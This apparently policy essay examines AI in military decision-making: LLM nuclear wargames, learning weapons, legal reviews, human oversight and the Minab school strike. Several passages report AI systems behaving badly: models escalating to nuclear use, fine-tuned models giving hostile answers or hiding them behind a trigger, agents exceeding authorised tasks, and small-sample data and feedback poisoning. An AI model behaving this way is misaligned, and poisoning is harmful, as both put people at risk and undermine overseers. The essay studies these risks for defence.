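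Payne's 2026 study put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two fictional nuclear powers for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In Payne's count, tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games. But the count includes every choice above a certain level, including two that were threats against cities rather than attacks, so it probably overstates actual use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of a rule that sometimes pushed a choice to a higher level by accident. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

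For anyone writing objectives, the most important result is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost every game against the other models. In scenarios that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won 75% of its games. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just after Gemini had predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. A minister who added "before winter" to an order might not expect so large a change. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, some of which strongly encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably "survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

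*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same prompt in different languages. The models advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate, and were told that their leadership expected them to "WIN". Each model answered 30 times in each condition. When the two sides were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

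In a follow-up test of the same winning position, Claude Sonnet received an English prompt and an instruction to reason in a particular language. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game, where launching guaranteed victory, with no mention of civilians. The experiment therefore shows more about how models decide what an order to win leaves unspecified than about what they would advise in a real crisis.

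The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios with real countries in the leading role, producing about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, but nuclear use itself in under 2%. The combined average for threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

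Each question was asked five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from a setting that lets chance affect each answer. A ministry could turn that setting down, which would make the advice more consistent but no closer to what the government wants. The study has no human answers for comparison, and experts might also disagree with one another.

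Payne and Touchent used prompts that stressed victory or survival and said little about what the government would refuse to do, so their experiments do not rule out expressing a political purpose in ordinary language. A ministry could write better orders that included its limits and reasons, but it could not tell from reading them how much force a given model would choose. It would have to test the exact wording many times, in the language its forces use, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

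### When war aims change

An objective that fits the start of a war may be wrong a few months later. In the Korean War, the United States changed its aim twice in about a year. Its first aim, when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, was to restore the old border. After the successful landing at Inchon in September, President Truman let his forces go north to unify the country. China then intervened, and by the following summer the United States was seeking an armistice near the line where the war had begun.

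How easily people can change a machine's objective depends on how engineers built it in. If the battery calculates *p* separately and then multiplies it by *V*, an officer can enter a new *V*. Suppose a hospital starts to depend on the power station and ministers raise *V* from five interceptors to 20. With *p* still at one in ten, an early shot is now worth two interceptors and uses one, so the battery goes back to firing early at the next drone. Many learned systems do not separate prediction from value judgments. Reinforcement learning often produces a single policy whose parameters combine predictions with the designers' value judgments. To change the objective, engineers then have to change the score, retrain the policy and repeat the tests.

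An AI agent can receive a new instruction in seconds, but its notes and unfinished sub-goals may still reflect the old one. An agent instructed to help stop an invasion might note that bridges are priority targets. If the cabinet then agrees a ceasefire that depends on refugees crossing those bridges, somebody has to find and delete that note.

The new objective also has to reach the machine, which must tell a real order from an enemy forgery. Rejecting a real order can be as harmful as obeying a forged one. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting until 1974 because he thought the news of Japan's surrender was an enemy trick. He stopped only when his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of duty.

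Delay is unavoidable for machines out of contact. If a navy had 200 underwater drones that each surfaced for orders every ten days, on a staggered schedule, then three days after a ceasefire about 60 would have received the news and 140 would still be pursuing the old objective. The navy could make each drone's permission to attack expire five days after its last contact. All attacks would then stop within five days of the ceasefire, but during the war each drone would spend half its time unable to attack. Surfacing every five days would avoid that, but the enemy would be more likely to find the drones.

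Admirals can estimate those risks, but ministers have to decide how long the drones may keep fighting after the government has ended the war. An expiry date also can only stop the drones. If the cabinet wants them to protect a shipping lane instead of attacking one, it still has to wait for them to surface.

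## Do constraints hold while the system learns?

A new order may take days to reach a machine, and until it arrives the government depends on the limits it set earlier. Learning can undermine those limits in three ways. It can overwrite a limit that was itself learned. It can leave a limit untouched but make the estimates the limit relies on inaccurate. It can also lead the system to take a series of actions that are each permitted but together do harm.

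### Limits the system can unlearn

Engineers train some limits into a model instead of coding them separately. The team behind the X-62A fighter tests trained its AI agents to follow rules about where they could fire, and companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests. These limits are stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so an update meant to improve something unrelated can weaken them.

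The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it a little further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In *Nature* in January 2026, the team reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

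The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. An engineer checking new training data for dangers would have struggled to predict that difference. Betley and colleagues also produced a model that gave hostile answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so testers who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

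Small models can go wrong in the same way. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a drone.

A constraint on an agent can weaken even when the agent's parameters don't change. Shuai Shao and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) by letting a coding agent build up a memory of its earlier work while its model's 480 billion parameters stayed frozen. The agent refused about 99% of requests for harmful code before it had this memory and about 54% afterwards.

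These results undermine the assumption that engineers can update one skill without changing anything else. None of the models controlled a weapon, though, and the percentages are a poor guide to how often a battery's limits would fail. In 2026, AI agents also repeatedly went beyond the tasks people had authorised. A government has good reason to keep its most important limits in separate code that learning cannot alter, as the X-62A team did with its limits on dangerous flying.

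### A fixed cap and a false estimate

Code that enforces a constraint separately from the learning system still needs information. The air-defence battery could choose among three firing policies, and the ministry had capped wrongful engagements at 0.10 a day. That cap ruled out policy C, which would shoot down the most drones but also fire at innocent aircraft about 30 times in 100 days. Suppose the battery is following policy B. Its cameras record everything that flies past, and its software uses the recordings to calculate what each policy would have shot at.

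The enemy now sends foam decoys with the shape and markings of light aircraft. When they run out of power, they land in the fields, where the crew collects them and correctly labels their camera images as decoys. From these labels, the camera model learns that small propeller aircraft are nearly always decoys. Of the 30 innocent aircraft that C would hit in 100 days, the model now recognises only four and records the other 26 as decoys. For simplicity, we assume that the estimates for A and B stay correct.

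| Policy | Intercepts per day | True wrongful engagements per day | Battery's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 9 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

C now appears safer and more effective than B and satisfies the cap, so the battery switches to it. The battery now has a nearly nine in ten chance of firing at an innocent aircraft within a week. Nobody has changed the cap, and every label the crew entered was true, but the labels were misleading because the enemy had chosen what the crew would find.

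An enemy might care more about causing the resulting accident than about getting the drones through. The American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about autonomous weapons that an incident could lead another country to restrict American access, bases or overflight. He thought this made adversaries more likely to cause incidents deliberately by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

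Such an attack may need very little material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

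An attacker can also change what a system learns by poisoning its feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Almog Hilel and colleagues simulated a single user who could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The user prompted the model to give either a false answer or a normal one at random, then voted for the false ones. After the usual training on user votes, the model was more likely to give the false answers to other people. The enemy in the battery's case has similar access, since it cannot edit the software but can influence what the battery sees and what the crew records.

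Estimates can also go wrong without an attacker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one theatre can overfit it to that theatre and make it worse in places that its original training data covered but where nobody has tested it since. A battery that had adapted to a winter of decoys around one power station might misjudge aircraft when the army moved it to the coast, even though it had passed its tests there a year earlier.

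### Which methods would catch the error

Replacing the cap with a penalty weight would not help. With the true figures, the battery chose C over B only if the weight was below 4, but with the false estimate it chooses C at any weight below 100. The adjustable weight that many algorithms use to enforce a cap would do worse, because the algorithm would lower it in response to the false estimate of 0.04.

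A cap of 0.02 would exclude C, but it would also exclude B, and the ministry would lose two intercepts a day. It would admit C if the enemy pushed C's estimate below 0.02. A safety margin would also be hard to choose. If the ministry doubled every estimate before comparing it with the cap, C would still pass, at 0.08. If it tripled them, C would fail at 0.12, but so would B at 0.15. The estimate for C is 7.5 times too low, and the ministry would have no obvious way of knowing that beforehand.

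A shield that relies on the camera model to judge whether a target is innocent will repeat the camera model's mistake. A shield that uses only radar positions and a map could block shots inside the corridor that a local flying club uses, which would protect the club's aircraft whatever the camera model had learned. But enemy drones could then fly down the corridor without being shot at. A gate that blocks any shot at an aircraft sending a civilian signal would protect aircraft that send one, but not those whose transmitters have failed.

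The most dependable method is to test each policy on recordings that the learner has never used and the enemy could not have influenced. Suppose the ministry had locked away a few thousand recordings of ordinary air traffic before the war, all labelled by people. If the battery had to run C on these recordings before switching to it, the test would reveal many of the mistakes that the battery's own estimate missed. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires something similar for the AI systems it covers. The independent test data must not overlap with the training data, and testers may not share it with the developers.

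Locked recordings help only if they include light aircraft, and they become less representative as both sides change their equipment. The manual therefore calls for the test data to grow over time, but the enemy has the most influence over data collected on the battlefield.

The crew could also count actual mistakes. If C's risk were 0.04 a day, the chance of three or more wrongful engagements in ten days would be below 1%, so a third in that time would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. At the true rate, the third would come after about ten days on average, and by then the battery would have fired at three innocent aircraft. Counting is therefore a poor last resort for a weapon, although it is useful where errors do little damage.

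### Permitted steps that add up

A constraint on single actions, or on one day at a time, can miss a gradual change. For example, the battery must report any change of more than a quarter in its average firing distance. If the software compares each day with the day before, the battery can shorten the distance by a fifth every day without triggering a report, going from 8 kilometres to 2.1 in six days. Comparing each day with the version that the ministry had approved would trigger a report on the second day, when the distance fell to 5.1 kilometres.

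Groups of machines can do the same with resources. Suppose a network of missile batteries may move up to 10% of any battery's current stock elsewhere each day. After ten days of transfers at that limit, the battery that guards the capital would have about 35% of its original missiles. An officer could defend each transfer as a response to that day's attacks, but a cabinet would expect to decide for itself whether to leave the capital with about a third of its missiles.

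Engineers can deal with both examples by limiting running totals as well as daily changes. But this works only for totals that somebody thought to track, and nobody had thought to track where the wreckage was falling. A broader check would run the approved version and the current version through the same simulated week, then list every large difference in the results, such as missiles left, drones missed and places hit by debris. An officer could notice a harmful pattern in that list even if nobody had written a rule against it. The list would show debris hitting the suburb only if the simulation's map included the suburb.

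### Reviewing a weapon that changes

The main legal check on a new weapon is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties that are studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no procedure, and only a handful of states are publicly known to conduct regular reviews. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own reviews began earlier.

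Traditionally, the reviewer considers the weapon itself and leaves the choice of targets to the people who will use it. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice, so the reviewer also has to consider how reliably it can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The standard varies even for soldiers. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia expected a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, whereas at least two states' rules of engagement demand "reasonable certainty". It is unclear how either phrase would translate into an error rate for a machine.

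To approve in advance everything a weapon might learn in operation, reviewers would have to foresee what it might encounter, what it might learn from each encounter, and whether the resulting behaviour would be lawful. Zena Assaad and Tim McFarland think this may be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews after the weapon enters service. These reviews are meant to prevent unlawful use, but the weapon may use a newly learned behaviour in combat before a lawyer examines it.

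Assaad and McFarland resolve this by requiring reviews to be frequent enough that each covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next one. If reviewers can be confident of that coverage, the weapon will not behave in unreviewed ways on the battlefield, and the reviews together satisfy Article 36.

The condition connects the speed of learning to the calendar:

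range to review = largest change per day × days until the next approval

Suppose engineers let the battery change its firing distance by at most 200 metres a day, and lawyers review it every seven days. The first review would have to cover every distance from 8 kilometres down to 6.6. The battery would need 30 days to reach 2 kilometres, with four more reviews along the way. At one of them, the reviewers would have found that wreckage would fall on houses at the distances allowed for the next week. They could have stopped the change there or asked the ministry to decide. However, the slower change would have meant firing expensive missiles at foam targets for several more weeks.

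The speed limit has to apply to the battery's behaviour, measured from outside the model. Limiting how far the parameters may move is easier to program but gives much weaker assurance, because a tiny change in them can switch the decision from "hold" to "fire" for a target near the boundary. Some kinds of learning also have no natural scale. A 200-metre change in firing distance is easy to interpret, but it is much harder to define how much change to allow in a week in how a camera model identifies light aircraft.

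### The number of reviewers

Units that learn separately each need their own review. If an army has 500 of these batteries and each takes two hours a week to review, that is 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time reviewers. They would have to understand both machine learning and the law of war, and they would need recent data from units that may be under fire or out of contact. If ten batteries a week learned something unacceptable and the reviewers caught 95% of such cases, they would still miss about one every two weeks.

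Automation could reduce the work. Researchers have proposed weapons that report on their own learning and signal when they may need a new legal review. Such a signal would be useful if the firing distance changed, because that is easy to measure. It would be less useful after the decoys had corrupted the cameras, because the battery would appear from its own records to have become safer.

Alternatively, the batteries could send their data to a central team, which would train one shared update each week, test it and distribute it to all 500. The same 25 reviewers could spend 1,000 hours on that one version, instead of two hours on each of 500. They could run long simulations, consult pilots and look for effects on people that nobody had asked about. After an accident, investigators would also have only one version to examine.

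A shared update would carry any error that the reviewers missed to every battery at once, although the army could limit this by trying the update on ten of them first. Pooling data can also spread the effects of an attack. Decoys that deceived one battery would supply about 0.2% of the pooled data. Souly's experiments suggest that even such a small share could do harm, at least in language models, because the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. The central team should therefore record which battery supplied each example, so that it can remove a deceived battery's data and train again.

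With shared updates, the batteries would no longer learn in operation. People would retrain them between missions, and each would run a frozen model for a week. That would be a sensible trade-off for many systems, but a jammer often cannot wait for a weekly update, so its reviewers would have to rely on narrow limits on what it may transmit.

### American rules for changed systems

American policy already requires some testing of weapons that change. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires two senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if it differs so substantially from the approved one that it falls outside what they agreed to. These differences can include its algorithms, missions,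 surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures.

The battery would probably be exempt from this process because the directive excludes operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed site against sudden or mass attacks and fire at objects, not people. The exemption makes sense for a defence that has seconds to react, but the civilian officials closest to the political leadership then need not review either the original battery or a changed one. The services must still arrange legal reviews of modifications, test any changes made after the first operational tests, and monitor whether new conditions require more testing.

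The presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A yearly review would be a large improvement on the gap of more than ten years between the 2012 and 2023 versions, but it would not by itself settle how to treat a weapon that changes within a week.

The Department of Defense manual requires program managers to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Test plans must state when and how often models are trained, and track each version of the model and its data. Testers must attempt data poisoning, help detect drift promptly, and support ways to return a system to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also describe unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system "learns and changes its behavior".

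These are close to the checks that the battery needed. But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, the systems most likely to change in service, until the Pentagon considers its test procedures for them mature. The rules would therefore cover a camera model trained on labelled pictures, but not a firing policy that the battery learned by trial and error or an AI agent built on a language model.

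### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone systems into use faster. Drones were flying over American bases while systems that might have stopped them were waiting for radio frequencies, network permissions and safety reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delay in handling requests as an operational risk.

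Two of the memo's rules matter for learning systems. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish a weapon's legal review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Once a system has passed a safety review for a particular configuration and use, the services may not repeat that review "unless a material change creates a new risk".

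Both rules are reasonable for a frozen system. If the army has established that a jammer is safe to use at an airfield, the navy gains little by repeating the assessment for an identical one. A joint task force, JIATF-401, will keep the technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures in one place, which would also help a central team review shared updates. The memo leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law or endanger the public.

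If lawyers receive data on the battery every seven days and take ten days over each review, they approve the data from day 0 on day 10 and the data from day 7 on day 17. Until day 17, the battery operates on a judgement about how it behaved on day 0. To meet Assaad and McFarland's standard, that judgement would have to cover 17 days of learning. At 200 metres a day, the range is 3.4 kilometres, compared with 1.4 kilometres for seven days of learning. Faster reviews would help, provided that lawyers save the time by sharing data and automating tests rather than by looking less carefully.

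The memo also changes reviewers' incentives. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401, and that reviewers are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office. A corrected version, dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It also routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

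Recording the risk of waiting is fair, since a base without defences is also in danger. But a reviewer who suspects that a battery has learned something harmful will often have only that suspicion to put in the signed explanation. Interim approvals could suit a learning weapon well if each one expired after a few days and covered only a stated range of behaviour. If officials kept renewing an approval without new tests, the battery could change and no longer behave as it did when it was first approved.

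### When a learned change is material

In its ordinary meaning, "a material change" can include one that the weapon makes to itself. The usual practice of weapons reviews also allows this reading. States that carry out reviews generally treat a weapon as new if a modification alters its behaviour in a legally significant way, and the ICRC also counts modifications that alter a weapon's function. These rules were intended for modifications made by people, but Assaad and McFarland see no difficulty in applying the same idea to changes that the system makes automatically.

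Someone who wanted to avoid another review could argue the opposite, because the battery has the same serial number, launcher and learning procedure when it fires at 2 kilometres as when it fired at 8, and it still defends the same power station against drones. Its configuration is unchanged if "configuration" means the hardware and the software release. If the term includes the learned parameters, every update creates a new configuration, and the ban on repeat reviews would almost never apply to a battery that updates itself each hour.

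Neither reading is workable, because a rule based on parameters would require lawyers to review thousands of trivial changes, and one based on the software release would miss the important ones. A better test is whether the weapon's effects have changed: whom it endangers, what it fails to protect, and how often it makes mistakes. By that test, moving the wreckage from fields to houses and switching to policy C were both clearly material changes. A battery that learned to aim a tenth of a second faster would not need a new review.

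This test is hard to apply because often only a review can reveal that a system's effects have changed. Under the memo, a service can repeat the safety review only after a material change that creates a new risk, but it may need the review to find that risk. The difficulty is greater when a system modifies itself, because there may be nobody to report the change, whereas engineers know when they have modified a system.

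A force could avoid this by automating the first check and leaving the review to people. Whenever the parameters or an agent's notes changed, a computer would run the new version through the locked recordings and the standard simulated week. It would flag the version for human review if any measured effect differed from the approved version's by more than a set amount. For the battery, the measured effects would have to include the number of houses within reach of the debris.

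## Can people oversee systems that act faster than they do?

A computer can flag a changed system for human review within seconds, but this protects people only if the reviewer can act. Supervisors need enough time to step in, accurate information about what the system is doing, the competence to recognise when something is wrong, and the power and willingness to refuse. If one of these is missing, the rest can be useless, as happened when the officer with the battery's stop switch lacked information about the wreckage.

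### Review delay

A person can stop an action only if

time until the action is irreversible > time to notice + time to decide + time for the order to take effect

Burak Oktenli's June essay for the Modern War Institute considers weapons that act by default while a person watches. He argues that any action such a weapon completes before the person can intervene lacks authority, and that an enemy can plan around this kind of supervision. He slightly overstates the point about authority, because a government can authorise an action in advance, as Eisenhower did for his nuclear commanders. But if the action is over before the officer on duty can intervene, nobody has supervised it in practice.

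Learning can lengthen or shorten the time a person has to intervene. Suppose the battery's crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, and an officer needs ten seconds to judge a shot and cancel it. The interceptor flies at 500 metres a second towards a drone approaching at 50. If the battery fires when the drone is eight kilometres away, the two meet after about 14.5 seconds, so the officer has 4.5 seconds to spare. If the battery learns to wait until the drone is two kilometres away, they meet after about 3.6 seconds. The officer still has the same screen, button and orders, and the ministry's documents still describe a human on the loop, but the officer can no longer judge and cancel any shot in time.

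The ministry could restore the veto by making the battery wait for approval, but at two kilometres the wait would take up ten of the 40 seconds before the drone arrives.

### The speed of the Iran campaign

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, raised the problem of review time on a much larger scale. According to Homeland Security Newswire, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving them one at a time would barely have had time to read each file. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had about 29 minutes per target.

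Both figures assume that the reviews took place on the day of the strikes, but many probably happened much earlier. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at a briefing on 2 March that the operation followed months and sometimes years of planning against this set of targets, and that strikes had hit hundreds of pre-planned targets (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Central Command counted just over 1,250 targets struck in the first two days (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*). The second day therefore added only about 250, or one every six minutes, as one would expect if the force began with a prepared list. The public record does not show how many teams reviewed targets or how long they spent on each.

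Some evidence suggests that staff now spend much less time on each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, though humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that an army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. If the two teams handled the same number of targets, the staff time for each fell by 99%. Much of the work eliminated was presumably clerical, such as copying coordinates from one system to another, but it also gave more people a chance to notice a mistake.

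### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026). An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to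 the main targeting database. Planners loaded the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Unnamed officials involved in it told the Los Angeles Times that many small failures had led to the strike. The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets, and Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Staff cuts had also reduced the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one from any such team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

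Their criticism of AI therefore concerns how people relied on it. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Maven ordered the strike by itself.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database alerts warning that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". This account and the other officials' account could both be right, since the staff who trusted Maven may not have seen the alerts. If so, some people involved in the Minab attack lacked information, while others had it but were unwilling to let it delay the attack.

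There was probably enough time to check the targets. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with recent satellite images, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. Caine said American forces had spent 30 days moving into position. Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Pete Hegseth that the school had been on preselected lists of "verified targets", so somebody had apparently recorded a check that was either out of date or inadequate.

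Software may make such checks easier. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some. Targeting experts told Bloomberg News that automatically comparing targets with public maps could also help. Either tool might have identified the school, but commanders who had bypassed earlier alerts could have bypassed these too.

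Political leaders and legislators also need to learn of such failures while they can still correct them. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers still launching strikes, and that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The investigator reportedly submitted a first report in April. In October, senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By then Congress had waited about six months for a report on a targeting process the Pentagon was still using.

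### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software can identify targets and, in some modes, fire at them without further orders. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because its flight path matched the stored criteria. The British board of inquiry later found the criteria too broad, since they covered missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which made it harder to check with units that had a wider view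 of the sky. The crew believed a missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

Within two days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before any missile could launch. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April, operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile heading towards them. It was a false track, probably caused by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently to prepare for firing. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles hit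 a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The Tornado was shot down even though there was a human in the loop, because a crew with one minute and a wrong label on the screen had little basis for refusing to fire. In the Navy case, people had added a safeguard without fully understanding how it would work with the automatic mode.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's heavy reliance on automatic operation and the training of crews to trust its software. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within view of some 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If the system fired wrongly once per million chances, three million chances would produce three wrong shots on average. Patriot's software did not learn during the war, so the friendly-fire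 deaths are evidence about fast automation, not adaptation.

### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The experiment varied how the adviser was described and whether its advice was right, so it could distinguish useful trust from excessive trust.

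People with the least knowledge and experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI that taught what the system could do but not how it fails could therefore make an operator more likely to accept a wrong answer. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may differ in a trained crew.

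In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues put civilians through a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, decided whether to fire, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in more than half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

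Research on military users deals mostly with their attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed cadets and senior officers and describes a "trust paradox", in which they may support fielding AI systems that they do not fully trust. This could be healthy if the officers keep checking the output, or dangerous if they use the system because everyone else does. Researchers would have to watch trained crews work under time pressure to find out which is more common.

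People also make mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He gave permission to fire, but the shots were aimed at the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he wants people to keep making the decision to kill.

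He was wrong even though his sources agreed. Likewise, a supervisor gains little from a second source that shares the first one's error. For example, if the battery labels a light aircraft as a decoy, an officer learns more by phoning the local flying club than by checking the battery's confidence score.

### When experience goes out of date

Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that knowing AI well offers some protection against automation bias. Knowing one system well may offer less protection if that system has changed. Suppose the battery's labels are right 99% of the time and its crew has learned to trust them. The system then learns from the enemy's decoys, and its accuracy on light aircraft falls to 70%, while its accuracy on other tracks stays the same. If one track in 50 is a light aircraft, the crew can expect about eight wrong labels in the next 500 tracks instead of five. That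 small increase could easily be chance. But about three of the eight mislabelled tracks are now light aircraft with people on board, compared with about one in every 5,000 tracks before the change.

An update can cause trouble even when it makes the system more accurate. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), with people who used an AI adviser's recommendations and learned when to overrule it. Some updates improved the adviser but made the team perform worse, because the new version made mistakes in situations where users had learned to rely on it. The researchers measured how well a new version preserves the old one's successes:

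compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version of the battery's camera model labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the new one labels 930 correctly. If the new version is wrong on 40 of the 900 that the old one got right, its compatibility is 860 ÷ 900, or about 96%. The model has improved overall, but the crew is likely to overlook those 40 mistakes. Engineers can train the model to avoid such new mistakes, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a weapon with a human supervisor.

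### Keeping the crew's knowledge current

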